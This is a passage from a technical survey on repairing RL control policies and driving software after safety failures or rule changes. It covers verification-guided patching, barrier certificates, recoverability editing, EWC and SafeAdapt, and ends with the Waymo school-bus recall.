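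Counterexamples can also help choose where fine-tuning episodes start. In *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), a verification tool computes, step by step, every state that a decision-tree policy can reach. If some of these states are unsafe, the program traces them back to an earlier point, where there may still be time to act. Half of the fine-tuning episodes then start from such earlier points.

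In one of König and colleagues' tasks, a car had to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth. They counted a policy as safe if it provably reached the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the 12 original policies met this standard, but 53 of 60 fine-tuning runs with counterexamples produced one that did. Without counterexamples, 46 of 60 runs succeeded, so most of the improvement came from further training and from keeping only the versions that did better in verification.

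The other task was to balance a pole on a cart. The average number of steps for which the tool could prove safety rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with counterexamples and to 85.2 without them. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of a possible 500, and the tool usually ran out of memory before it could prove safety for the full 200 steps. Engineers might still want such a tool because testing can miss rare failures. One policy in the experiments had a nearly perfect return and dropped the pole or left the track from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss these failures.

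### Patching individual cells

Fine-tuning a neural network on counterexamples still changes parameters that the network uses elsewhere. Anisimov and colleagues limit this effect by keeping the parameters within a region they have certified as safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead leave the original controller unchanged and add patches to it.

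Their controllers divide the possible states into many small cells and choose a single action in each. When the verification tool finds that a cell leads to danger, the method, ReachECO, looks for a better action there. If every action leads to danger, it goes back a step and tries to change the action in an earlier cell. On the wet road, it would start with the car 10 metres from the bus and work back until it reached the cell where braking still helps. Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of changes that satisfies them all. The patched policy is

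π′(s) = π(s) + Σ g_q(s) Δ_q

where Δ_q is the correction for cell q, and g_q(s) is 1 if s lies in that cell and 0 otherwise. In all other cells, the controller's output is exactly the same as before.

Kresse and colleagues compared this approach with other ways of repairing a policy, using a task in which a car must avoid hitting a slower one ahead. They gave every method in the table a description of the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

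| Repair | Share of controller changed | Time | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO patches | 8.2% | 2 s | yes |
| Fine-tuning, same type of controller | 96.9% | 25 s | yes |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary neural network | 47.8% | 1,760 s | yes |
| Local patches, ordinary neural network | 1.2% | 88 s | no |

The ordinary network's patches could be so small partly because it was safer to begin with. ReachECO also worked without the description of unavoidable crashes, but it then changed 12.6% of the controller and took 19 seconds.

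In another test, a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 runs, but the verification tool could not rule out a violation after three steps. Patching 39 cells allowed the tool to prove the car safe. Some of these patches may have been unnecessary, because the tool overestimates the set of states the car can reach.

ReachECO returns either a controller it has proved safe or "unknown". The proof requires a model of how the car moves, and the experiments had only a few state variables.

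### Barrier certificates

ReachECO proves safety by following every state the controller can reach. A barrier certificate proves it with a single function, B, that assigns a number to every state. Lv and colleagues require it to satisfy three conditions:

B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s

B(s′) ≤ λB(s) for every state s outside the unsafe set

s′ is the state that follows s under the policy, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The agent starts where B is zero or negative, and the third condition keeps B at or below zero after every step. Since B is positive throughout the unsafe set, the agent can never enter that set.

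Suppose a robot starts between 0 and 1 metres along a track. At each step it covers half the remaining distance to a charger at 2 metres, so s′ = s/2 + 1. The track ends in a drop at 5 metres. The function B(s) = s − 4 is a valid certificate with λ = 0.5. B is at most −3 at the start and at least 1 from the drop onwards. The third condition becomes s/2 − 3 ≤ s/2 − 2, which is always true.

Now someone leaves a box on the track between 1.7 and 1.8 metres. A robot that starts at 1 metre moves to 1.5 and then to 1.75, where it hits the box. The certificate fails too, because B(1.75) is −2.25 and should now be positive. The old certificate and policy still work near the drop, so Lv and colleagues replace them only near the box.

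### Repair around a new obstacle

Their method first draws a repair region around the obstacle. By default, the region extends twice the obstacle's width beyond it on each side, so for the box on the track it runs from 1.5 to 2 metres. Outside this region, the original policy and certificate still apply. Inside it, the method needs a local certificate that is zero or negative wherever the robot can enter, is positive in the obstacle, and meets the same third condition.

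The local certificate reuses most of an existing neural network, called the template. The network's earlier layers turn a state into a list of features φ, and its last layer multiplies these by weights w and adds them up:

B_new(s) = w · φ(T(s))

The function T shifts and stretches the new region to match the one the template was built for. Because the method keeps the features and changes only w, each condition is a linear inequality in w. For example, if a point where the robot enters the region has features (1, 2), the first condition there is w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 0.

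The conditions have to hold at infinitely many points, but a computer can check only finitely many. The method therefore checks a grid and adds a safety margin. If B_new can change by at most 4 per metre and every point is within 1 centimetre of a grid point, then a value of −0.04 or lower at a grid point guarantees that B_new is not positive anywhere nearby. With all the inequalities collected in a matrix A and the margins in b, the method solves this linear program:

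minimise ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … subject to A w ≤ −b + ξ and ξ ≥ 0

Each ξ measures how far one inequality is from holding, and a separate limit on the size of w keeps the margins valid. If the minimum is zero, the weights give a valid local certificate for the current policy, and the policy needs no further change.

If the minimum is positive, no last-layer weights can prove the policy safe on this grid. The method then also adjusts the local policy slightly, using the sum of the ξ values as a loss, and solves the linear program again. It repeats these steps until the sum reaches zero or time runs out. As a last resort, it trains a new policy and certificate from scratch, but only for the repair region.

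Finally, the method checks the region's border. A different certificate applies on each side, so even if both are valid, they may not guarantee safety when the robot crosses. The method uses upper and lower bounds on both functions to confirm that B can't become positive as the robot enters or leaves the region.

### How local repair performed

Lv and colleagues tested repairs on four simulated control tasks, adding five obstacles to each, one after another. All 20 repairs succeeded. The average repair took 99 seconds, the median 29 seconds, and the longest more than 15 minutes.

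The first obstacle took the longest to repair in three of the four tasks. Changing the certificate alone never repaired it, so the method adjusted the local policy in two tasks and retrained it in the other two. For later obstacles, the method used the previous repair, including its policy, as the template. The linear program alone was then enough in 15 of 16 cases.

Training a new policy and certificate for the whole environment succeeded in only 3 of the 20 cases within two hours. Local repair was about 3.5, 22 and 26 times faster in those three, which gives the average of 17.3 mentioned earlier. Lv and colleagues also tried two higher learning rates, and retraining then failed in every case, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for the failures. The 16.2% loss of reward is the average after all five obstacles.

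The size of the repair region matters. When the researchers shrank the margin around the obstacle to 60% of its default width, repair failed in all four tasks, presumably because the agent had too little room to avoid the obstacle. At 140%, the linear program alone was no longer enough in any task, and two needed local retraining.

Lv and colleagues also compared their repairs with a shield. The table shows the total computing time for 200 runs with three obstacles. The last column is calculated from these totals, assuming that the shield takes the same computing time in every run.

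| Task | Repair | Shield | Success with repair | Success with shield | Runs before repair is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | 100% | 97% | 34 |
| B2 | 115.4 s | 158.6 s | 100% | 99% | 146 |
| Mountain car | 379.3 s | 1,010.0 s | 100% | 100% | 76 |
| Pendulum | 1,101.5 s | 1,841.0 s | 100% | 100% | 120 |

The repaired agents also earned slightly more reward in each task. But if someone removes the obstacles after ten runs, the shield uses fewer resources. The shield can also start working immediately, while an agent that needs a repair has to wait or use a shield until the repair is finished.

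The method needs perception software to supply the obstacle's location, and its proof assumes that both this location and the model of the agent's movement are correct. If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can enlarge the unsafe region to allow for them, but they can't do this for an obstacle that the software missed.

The grid also limits the method to small problems. With 100 points for each state variable, a problem with two variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs a trillion. A car in traffic has many more than six variables.

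### Feasible and recoverable states

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) replaces the grid with neural networks that estimate where a driving policy needs correction. The paper defines a policy's feasible set as all the states from which it stays safe forever. A car that will brake too late to avoid a crash is already outside this set, even if it is safe now.

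In principle, a program can find the feasible set by starting with all the safe states and repeatedly removing those from which the policy's next action leads outside the set. This is like passing "unsafe" labels backwards, except that it considers only the action the policy would choose. A state can therefore be outside the feasible set even though a better policy could easily stay safe from there.

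The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some other sequence of actions can bring the car safely back into it. The original policy can then take over again, so the correction only has to learn how to return the car to the feasible set.

The edited policy has the form

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

where π is the original policy, whose parameters stay frozen, and δ is a new network called the residual branch. The gate g is 1 when the car needs a correction and 0 otherwise. With the gate closed, the output is exactly that of the original policy, so training the branch can't change decisions elsewhere by accident.

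To train the branch, Guan and Li use a score G for each state. If the car gets back to the feasible set after τ steps without an accident, G is β^τ, where β is slightly below 1. If it has an accident first or never gets back, G is 0. With β = 0.99, a recovery in ten steps scores 0.90. The best possible score is 1 inside the feasible set, 0 in unsafe states, and elsewhere satisfies

G(s) = β · max over actions a of G(s′)

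Training alternates between estimating G for the current branch and changing the branch to increase G. Guan and Li prove that, if the calculations are exact, this finds every recoverable state and the fastest way back from each. They also prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state.

In a simulation of a recorded situation from nuPlan, a dataset of real urban driving, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle waits to enter from the side. The original policy slows the car, the other vehicle pulls out, and the two collide after 14.1 seconds. With the edited policy, the gate opens three times for a total of 2.1 seconds. The branch makes the car speed up and move left, and it gets past with 53 centimetres to spare. Without either of the first two interventions, it crashes.

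The other vehicle in this test followed its recorded path whatever the car did, whereas a real driver might have braked or sped up. Teaching a car to speed up towards a red light is also questionable. Training rewards the branch for returning to the feasible set, and the definition of safety used for that set covers collisions and leaving the road but not traffic lights.

### Results on 1,708 driving scenarios

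Guan and Li then ran the original and edited policies in 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. They compared both policies with one they had fine-tuned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which could change all of the original network's parameters. The branch and the fine-tuned policy learned from the same data, which consisted of scenarios where the original policy drove unsafely.

The original policy was unsafe in 244 scenarios and safe in 1,464. The edited policy became safe in 117 of the unsafe scenarios (48.0%) and remained safe in 1,451 of the others (99.1%). The fine-tuned policy became safe in a similar share of the unsafe scenarios (45.5%), but remained safe in only 871 of the others (59.5%).

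| | Original | Edited | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before and still unsafe | 244 | 127 | about 133 |
| Safe before but now unsafe | 0 | 13 | 593 |
| Total unsafe scenarios | 244 | 140 | about 726 |

Fine-tuning therefore tripled the number of unsafe scenarios, even though it repaired nearly half of the original failures. Editing reduced the total by 43%. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 48%, which excludes the 13 new failures.

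In the scenarios that were safe before, the edited policy's average scores for comfort, efficiency and obeying traffic rules also stayed within half a point of the original policy's on a 100-point scale. The fine-tuned policy became more efficient but did much worse on comfort and rules.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because the training data contained none of the scenarios that the policy already handled well. Engineers often include such scenarios, or penalise large changes to the network, to keep fine-tuning from making safe behaviour unsafe. The result is strong evidence against fine-tuning on failures alone, but either precaution would probably have kept more of the safe scenarios safe.

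### Learned estimates of exact sets

The proof of safety assumes that engineers know the exact feasible and recoverable sets and that each action has only one possible outcome. Neither is true in traffic, so Guan and Li train networks to estimate the sets from simulated drives. If a drive ends without an accident, they label every state in it "feasible", even if the car would have crashed one second after the simulation stopped. They label every state before an accident "infeasible", even if another driver's unlikely mistake caused the accident.

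The gate opens when the estimated feasibility F falls below 0.3 and the estimated recoverability G is at least 0.1. It closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the gate from rapidly opening and closing, but it also leaves the original policy in control at F = 0.5 if the gate was already closed. The recoverability threshold is hard to interpret because, with the training discount of 0.99, a score of 0.1 could mean that the car is certain to recover in about 230 steps, or that it has a 10% chance of recovering almost immediately.

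The gate opened in 202 of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios (82.79%). In the other 42, the original policy drove unaided and presumably failed as before. If so, the branch intervened in 85 of the 202 without preventing the failure. It may have acted too late, or no action may have been good enough.

The gate also opened in 85 of the 1,464 originally safe scenarios (5.81%). The original policy would have completed all 85 safely, so these interventions were unnecessary, at least within the length of the scenario. Thirteen of the 85 became unsafe, so about 15% of the unnecessary interventions led to a failure. The high retention rate depends mostly on the gate staying closed, and much less on the branch driving well when the gate opens by mistake.

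### What the gate cannot repair

Even perfect estimates would not prevent every failure. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop or swerve is already beyond recovery. The gate stays closed in such states, although braking might make the crash less severe.

From other states, a good driver could stay safe but couldn't get back to the original policy's feasible set. Guan and Li show this in a simple motorway simulation. The original policy keeps to the centre of the main road when already near it, and otherwise steers away from it. On parts of the slip road, a different policy could drive safely, but the car can't return to the centre of the main road in time. Repairing these states would require a policy that can drive on the slip road by itself, which the branch does not learn to do.

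This restriction matters most after a rule change, which the nuPlan experiments did not test. Once passing stopped buses is illegal, a car that approaches one under the original policy is outside the feasible set. The branch can make the car stop, but the original policy would pull out to pass as soon as it resumed control, so the gate has to stay open until the bus leaves. That might work for a bus that stops for half a minute. But if a country switches from driving on the right to driving on the left, the original policy is illegal on practically every road. Its feasible set is then almost empty, so the branch has almost no states where it can hand back control, and the car needs a new policy.

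### Repaired or overridden?

If a policy is whatever turns observations into actions, then editing the car repairs its policy, because the network, gate and branch together behave better than the network did alone. ReachECO's patches count as a repair in the same sense. But the network inside the edited car still outputs the action that would cause the crash, so if engineers leave the branch out of a later software update, the old behaviour comes back, as it would if they left out a shield.

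Unlike a shield that blocks forbidden actions, the branch learns a sequence of actions that returns the car to situations the original policy can handle. This should reduce the repeated conflicts that can occur between a shield and its policy. However, a shield checks the replacement action against an explicit rule, while nothing checks the branch's actions. Engineers could get both advantages by putting a shield after the branch.

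The branch also depends on the policy engineers trained it for. If they improve the original network, its feasible set changes, and the old gate may open where the new policy needs no help or stay closed where it needs help. They must then retrain the gate's networks and the branch, whereas a shield that forbids passing stopped buses works with any policy.

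## Keeping earlier safe behaviour during a correction

A gate or a patch protects earlier behaviour by freezing the original network. Some corrections have to change the network itself, such as when a country switches to driving on the other side of the road. Training the network on a new requirement can cause catastrophic forgetting, where it loses earlier abilities, which can include obeying older rules. For example, the policy fine-tuned on its nuPlan failures stayed safe in only 59.5% of the scenarios it had previously handled safely.

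### How a new rule erases an old one

Suppose a new law requires cars to move out of the way of ambulances, and engineers fine-tune a self-driving car's network on ambulance encounters alone. Before fine-tuning, the network scores moving off at a red light at 5 and waiting at 8, so the car waits. One weight, w, is added to the score for moving off, both at red lights and near ambulances. Fine-tuning raises w from 0 to 4. Moving off at a red light now scores 9, so the car runs the light. The loss did not penalise this change because the training data contained no red lights.

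*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual explanation of forgetting, which is that training on a new task changes the weights that mattered for the old one. It also notes that forgetting doesn't occur if training mixes data from all the tasks. If only the rules have changed, a company that has kept its old recordings can relabel them and mix them into the training data, which is probably the first thing to try.

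Mixing works less well with some algorithms. Coursey and colleagues tried it with PPO, a popular algorithm that normally learns only from the policy's latest experience. With mixing, a simulated running robot earned about a quarter of the reward it earned with PPO alone, and the program ran out of memory on two larger problems.

How much a network will forget is also hard to predict. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are. Retraining a driving agent to follow a one-line amendment to a traffic law could therefore erase more of its earlier safe behaviour than engineers expect.

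### What average reward misses

Running red lights saves time, so the car in the example may earn more reward after the ambulance training than before. An engineer who checked only the average reward would then see an improvement. To detect the violations, the engineer has to measure them separately for each old rule, in situations where that rule applies.

Coursey and colleagues tested a robot arm that had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. They trained it with a method that limits expected cost, and it completed 85% of its tasks on average. But when the task changed from the tap to the button, the arm started tipping the mug much more often, although the rule about the mug hadn't changed. This first increase might only mean that the arm had not yet learned to avoid the mug on the way to the button. The tipping increased again when the arm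 later returned to the button, which is better evidence of forgetting.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the new task's loss L_new:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of parameter i after the old training, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each parameter back toward its old value, and the pull grows with the parameter's distance from that value and with F_i. F_i is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the parameter affects the network's outputs on the old task. For a policy, engineers estimate it by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action over a sample of old experience.

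The method is useful because it varies the stiffness between parameters. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every parameter the same stiffness in an image-recognition test, the network remembered more of the old task but couldn't learn the new one properly. With EWC, it could remember the old task and still learn the new one. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence. An ordinary agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, while an agent with EWC learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the benefit for image recognition but found that EWC made new learning slightly worse.

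A strong enough reward can still override the penalty, as Anisimov and colleagues point out. Suppose the ambulance training pulls w upwards with a constant force g, and the spring's stiffness λF is 10. The spring balances this force at w = g/10. If g = 20, w settles at 2, moving off at a red light scores 7, and the car still waits. If g = 40, w settles at 4 and the car runs the light.

A stiffer spring isn't always better. If the car needs w to be at least 2.5 to make way for ambulances, and it runs red lights once w exceeds 3, then with g = 40 the stiffness has to be between about 13.3 and 16. The car runs red lights if the stiffness is below this range, and doesn't learn to make way for ambulances if it is above. Engineers have to find the range by trial and error, and in a real network it may not exist.

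### Which behaviour the penalty protects

Estimates of parameter importance based on the Fisher information can also be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on the game Breakout. According to the Fisher information, noise in some directions should have had no effect, but it did as much harm as noise added to all the weights in smaller amounts for the more important ones. They concluded that they had been overconfident that some parameters were unimportant.

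Rare situations are a likely source of such errors. Coursey and colleagues estimate F from the last episode of each task. If the car met no red lights in that episode, the weights that make it stop at red lights may get almost no protection.

After a rule change, EWC also protects behaviour that has become illegal. Old recordings of cars passing stopped buses raise the estimated importance of the weights behind that manoeuvre, so the penalty discourages the change engineers want. Coursey and colleagues tested a variant that could help. It divides each sample's contribution to F by 1 plus the sample's cost. With a cost of 1 for each unlawful pass, those samples would count half as much.

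The test of this variant used a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. The robot lost and regained two of its legs at intervals, while the limit stayed the same. In the table, forgetting is the drop in reward when the robot returns to an earlier condition, as a share of the range of rewards. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit.

| Training method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
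|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| EWC, costly samples count less | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |
| EWC, cost subtracted from reward | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |

The variant had the highest reward and the least forgetting, but also the most speeding. The first three methods never trained the robot to obey a speed limit, so the speeding doesn't mean that it forgot one. The result shows that protecting unsafe behaviour less strongly isn't enough to correct it, and that training also has to give the agent an incentive to behave differently.

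Subtracting five times the cost from the reward gave the robot an incentive not to speed, and speeding fell by 97% compared with ordinary EWC. The same method did badly on the robot arm. It avoided the sudden increases in mug-tipping but completed only 14% of tasks, so the arm may have tipped fewer mugs because it did less.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The reported results for the running robot are identical to those of EWC without the cost term. Coursey and colleagues suspect the term was too weak. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

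### How SafeAdapt works

SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, finds a region of parameter values in which every policy obeys the old rules, then restricts training to that region.

The method first labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe. States where all actions are safe need no protection, so the program keeps only the other states, called safety-critical states, and lists the safe actions in each. Engineers don't have to write this list by hand if they can express the safety rule as a test that a program can run, such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe".

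The next step needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the parameters. Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. This total has to be high enough to guarantee that the likeliest action is safe, because the deployed agent always takes that one. If M is the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state, it is enough for the total to exceed

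M/(1 + M)

in every such state. For example, if three of four actions are safe, the total has to exceed 0.75. The three safe actions then have an average probability above 0.25, so at least one of them is above 0.25. The unsafe action has less than 0.25, so it can't be the likeliest.

Below the threshold, an agent can make a worse choice even when the total probability of its safe actions is higher. Suppose two of three actions are safe. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the agent chooses a safe action. If the safe actions have 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent chooses the unsafe action because it is now the most probable. The threshold of two thirds excludes both policies, although the first one chooses safely.

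The program then looks for a box around the current parameters, meaning a range for each one, in which the condition always holds. It can't test every point in the box, so it works out the lowest and highest values that each step of the network's calculation could produce. Suppose a second weight, v, adds to the score for waiting at a red light. If w can vary by up to a and v by up to b, the score for moving off is at most 5 + a and the score for waiting is at least 8 − b, so the car is certain to wait if a + b is below 3.

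SafeAdapt looks for the largest box by maximising the sum of the logarithms of these ranges. In the example, this makes a and b both nearly 1.5.

Finally, the program trains the car on the new task, and after each update it moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge. If the ambulance training pushes w to 4, the program resets it to just under 1.5. The car therefore keeps stopping at red lights, however strong the new reward is. But making way for ambulances requires w to be at least 2.5, so the car doesn't learn the new rule.

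A different box, with a = 2.7 and b = 0.2, would let w rise far enough for the ambulances while the car still stops at red lights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) develops the framework behind SafeAdapt. It suggests using a small sample of data from the next task to make the box wide where that task needs it. This suits new laws, because engineers usually know what a law requires before it takes effect. The paper also found that the largest boxes weren't the most useful, since late in the search the box grew mainly along weights that had little effect on the output.

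### Frozen lakes and poisoned apples

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. After the agent had learned one four-by-four lake, they moved the holes and trained it on the new layout. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

| Method | Safe choices in critical states, old lake | Runs without a fall, old lake | Reached goal, old lake | Reached goal, new lake |
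|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Agents updated with each of the three methods solved the new lake, so their scores there don't distinguish the methods. After plain fine-tuning, 88% of the choices in critical states were still safe, but nine of the ten agents fell into a hole, because one wrong choice on an agent's usual route is enough. None of the SafeAdapt agents fell, but one of the ten no longer reached the old goal. SafeAdapt guarantees that the agent stays safe on the old task, but not that it can still complete it.

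The results showed the opposite pattern in Poisoned Apple, a five-by-five grid where the agent should collect only the safe apples. No agent collected a poisoned apple when tested on the old layout, but only 93% of the choices in critical states were safe after fine-tuning or EWC, compared with 100% after SafeAdapt. The test runs didn't reach the states with unsafe choices, so an ordinary driving test could miss the same kind of damage. On the new layout, SafeAdapt and fine-tuning both earned a reward of 0.96, and EWC earned 0.86. On the old layout, the reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91 with SafeAdapt, no better than with fine-tuning.

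On an eight-by-eight lake, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record but solved the new layout in only 88% of runs, while the other methods always solved it. The EWC agents fell in 88% of runs on the old layout. EWC used the same penalty strength of 5,000 in both games, so it might have done better with a strength chosen for each problem.

The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, all of them labelled, so it does not apply to a real road. Every critical state must also have at least one safe action. The labels cover only the next step. On the wet road described earlier, engineers would therefore first have to propagate them backwards, so that continuing to drive when 60 metres from the bus counts as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest that a shield could supply such labels. The guarantee also covers only an agent that always takes its most likely action. An agent that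 tries random actions during training can still choose an unsafe one.

Large networks are another difficulty. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain that the calculated ranges become looser with each layer, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. For problems with too many states to list, their framework can instead limit the average error over a random sample. But as with an expected-cost limit, individual violations can still occur when the average is low.

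### Installing a rule that the policy breaks

SafeAdapt alone can't teach the car to make way for ambulances, because the box has to surround a policy that already obeys the rule, and the car's current policy breaks it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show that every method with this kind of guarantee has the same limit. The guarantee must hold for any new training data, including no data at all, which would leave the policy unchanged. The starting policy must therefore already be safe.

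After a rule change, engineers can use SafeAdapt to keep a car following the rules that remain in force while they teach it the new one by ordinary fine-tuning. They would label actions under the remaining rules and compute the box, then fine-tune the car with the new cost and return its parameters to the box after each update. Nothing guarantees that the car learns the new rule, so engineers have to test that separately. If the car has learned it, they can include the new rule in the next box.

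SafeAdapt also requires a starting policy that is safe under the old rules. In the experiments, the researchers gave each agent extra training until it chose safe actions in every critical state. A deployed policy may have hidden faults in states it rarely visits, and engineers would have to repair these before SafeAdapt could protect its earlier behaviour.

The box also doesn't stop a correction from changing other behaviour, as long as the new behaviour is safe. For example, a car that starts waiting behind parked delivery trucks stays inside the box, because waiting there is safe. Engineers could label needless waiting as forbidden, but each extra requirement leaves less room for the new rule.

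Another option is to keep the old safety skills outside the network that engineers retrain. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, train a separate network to recognise hazards and override the policy near them, then freeze it while the policy learns a new task. They assume the hazards are the same in every task. After a rule change, the frozen network would still recognise the old hazards but not the new one.

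### When old and new rules conflict

Suppose the car is waiting at a red light and an ambulance comes up behind it. The old rule forbids moving off and the new one forbids staying, so the car has no permitted action. SafeAdapt's labels would show this before training, because the list of safe actions for that state would be empty. EWC has no such check, and training with it produces a compromise between the old parameters and the new reward. The car may then creep into the junction without clearing the way.

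A shield doesn't resolve the conflict either, because it would have no permitted action to substitute. This is true even of a shield that combines several changing constraints, like the system in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026). *PoSafeNet* (2026) discusses constraints that require steering in opposite directions, where enforcing one worsens the violation of the other. It concludes that such constraints have to be ranked or combined.

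Combining rules as a weighted sum of penalties lets many small violations outweigh a serious one. If the rules are ranked instead, the agent first finds the actions that satisfy the most important rule, then uses the next rule to choose among them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reviews learning methods that use rankings, including one where the ranking depends on the state. Another method provably converges under certain assumptions but doesn't guarantee safety while the agent is learning.

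The ranking determines what SafeAdapt can protect. If red lights take priority, the car is already right to wait, and that state can stay in the protected set. If ambulances take priority, the old policy is wrong there, so engineers have to remove the state from the set and let fine-tuning change the car's behaviour in it. Someone with legal authority should decide the ranking, since it can't be determined from the training data.

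A network can also fail to learn two rules together even when they are compatible in every situation. With the box that limited w to 1.5, the car couldn't learn to make way for ambulances, although the law allowed it to obey both rules. When fine-tuning stalls at the edge of a box, engineers can try a larger network or a box with a different shape before concluding that the rules are incompatible.

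### Repeated corrections

A fleet that operates for ten years will need many corrections, and EWC adds a new set of quadratic penalties on parameter changes after each one. Two of these penalties on the same parameter act like a single penalty with their combined strength, centred between the two old values. Coursey and colleagues note that the total penalty grows with the number of tasks, which makes it harder to balance against reward and cost.

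With boxes, each update has to keep the weights inside every earlier box. Suppose the red-light box lets the weight w range from −2.7 to 2.7, and the ambulance training leaves w at 2.7. A new box that protects the ambulance rule runs from 2.5 to 2.9. The two boxes overlap from 2.5 to 2.7, so w has lost over 95% of its range after one correction. If a third rule needs w to be 2, the network has to learn it through other weights.

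Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw a similar effect when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. In the harder versions of the test, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, both for their method and for the alternatives. Keeping some old data helped considerably, because the program could then compute one box for all the tasks instead of intersecting separate ones.

This approach suits traffic rules because engineers can rerun the old tests whenever they need labels. In the example, if v is back at 0, a single new box for both rules could let w range from 2.5 to 2.9, twice the width of the overlap. If lawmakers later repeal the ambulance rule, engineers can leave it out of the next box and recover the lost range.

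Lv and colleagues repair a separate region around each new obstacle, which avoids shrinking the boxes, but they assume that the new unsafe region doesn't overlap the old ones. With traffic rules, more than one often applies in the same place, such as when a bus stops at a red light.

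## Confirming a correction in systems already in use

Researchers can rerun a grid world until they know how often a corrected policy fails, but a robotaxi company has to wait for its cars to meet the dangerous situation again, and then has to notice any mistakes they make. The best public record of an attempt to confirm a correction concerns how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses. US manufacturers have to report safety defects and their remedies to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, which publishes the reports.

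### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

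Waymo explained the fault in its recall report to NHTSA. Its cars have a feature that stops them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software update released on 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

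The law on school buses was already in force, so this was unsafe behaviour discovered in use rather than a rule change. It was unusual for a late discovery because the driving software had changed a few weeks earlier.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events. They wrote a fix that prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to file a recall. The report of 10 December covers 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

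By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software updates, as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. But school officials also pointed to at least three incidents after that date, according to The Washington Times (2025). Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

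One later violation had a different immediate cause, a remote human assistant's error. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

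The car stayed still until it received the wrong answer, so the feature Waymo had fixed doesn't seem to be the cause. This encounter would pass a test of that feature alone, but the school district counts it as a violation. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether they are confirming that a particular fault is gone or that the unsafe behaviour has stopped.

### A majority of incidents after the fix

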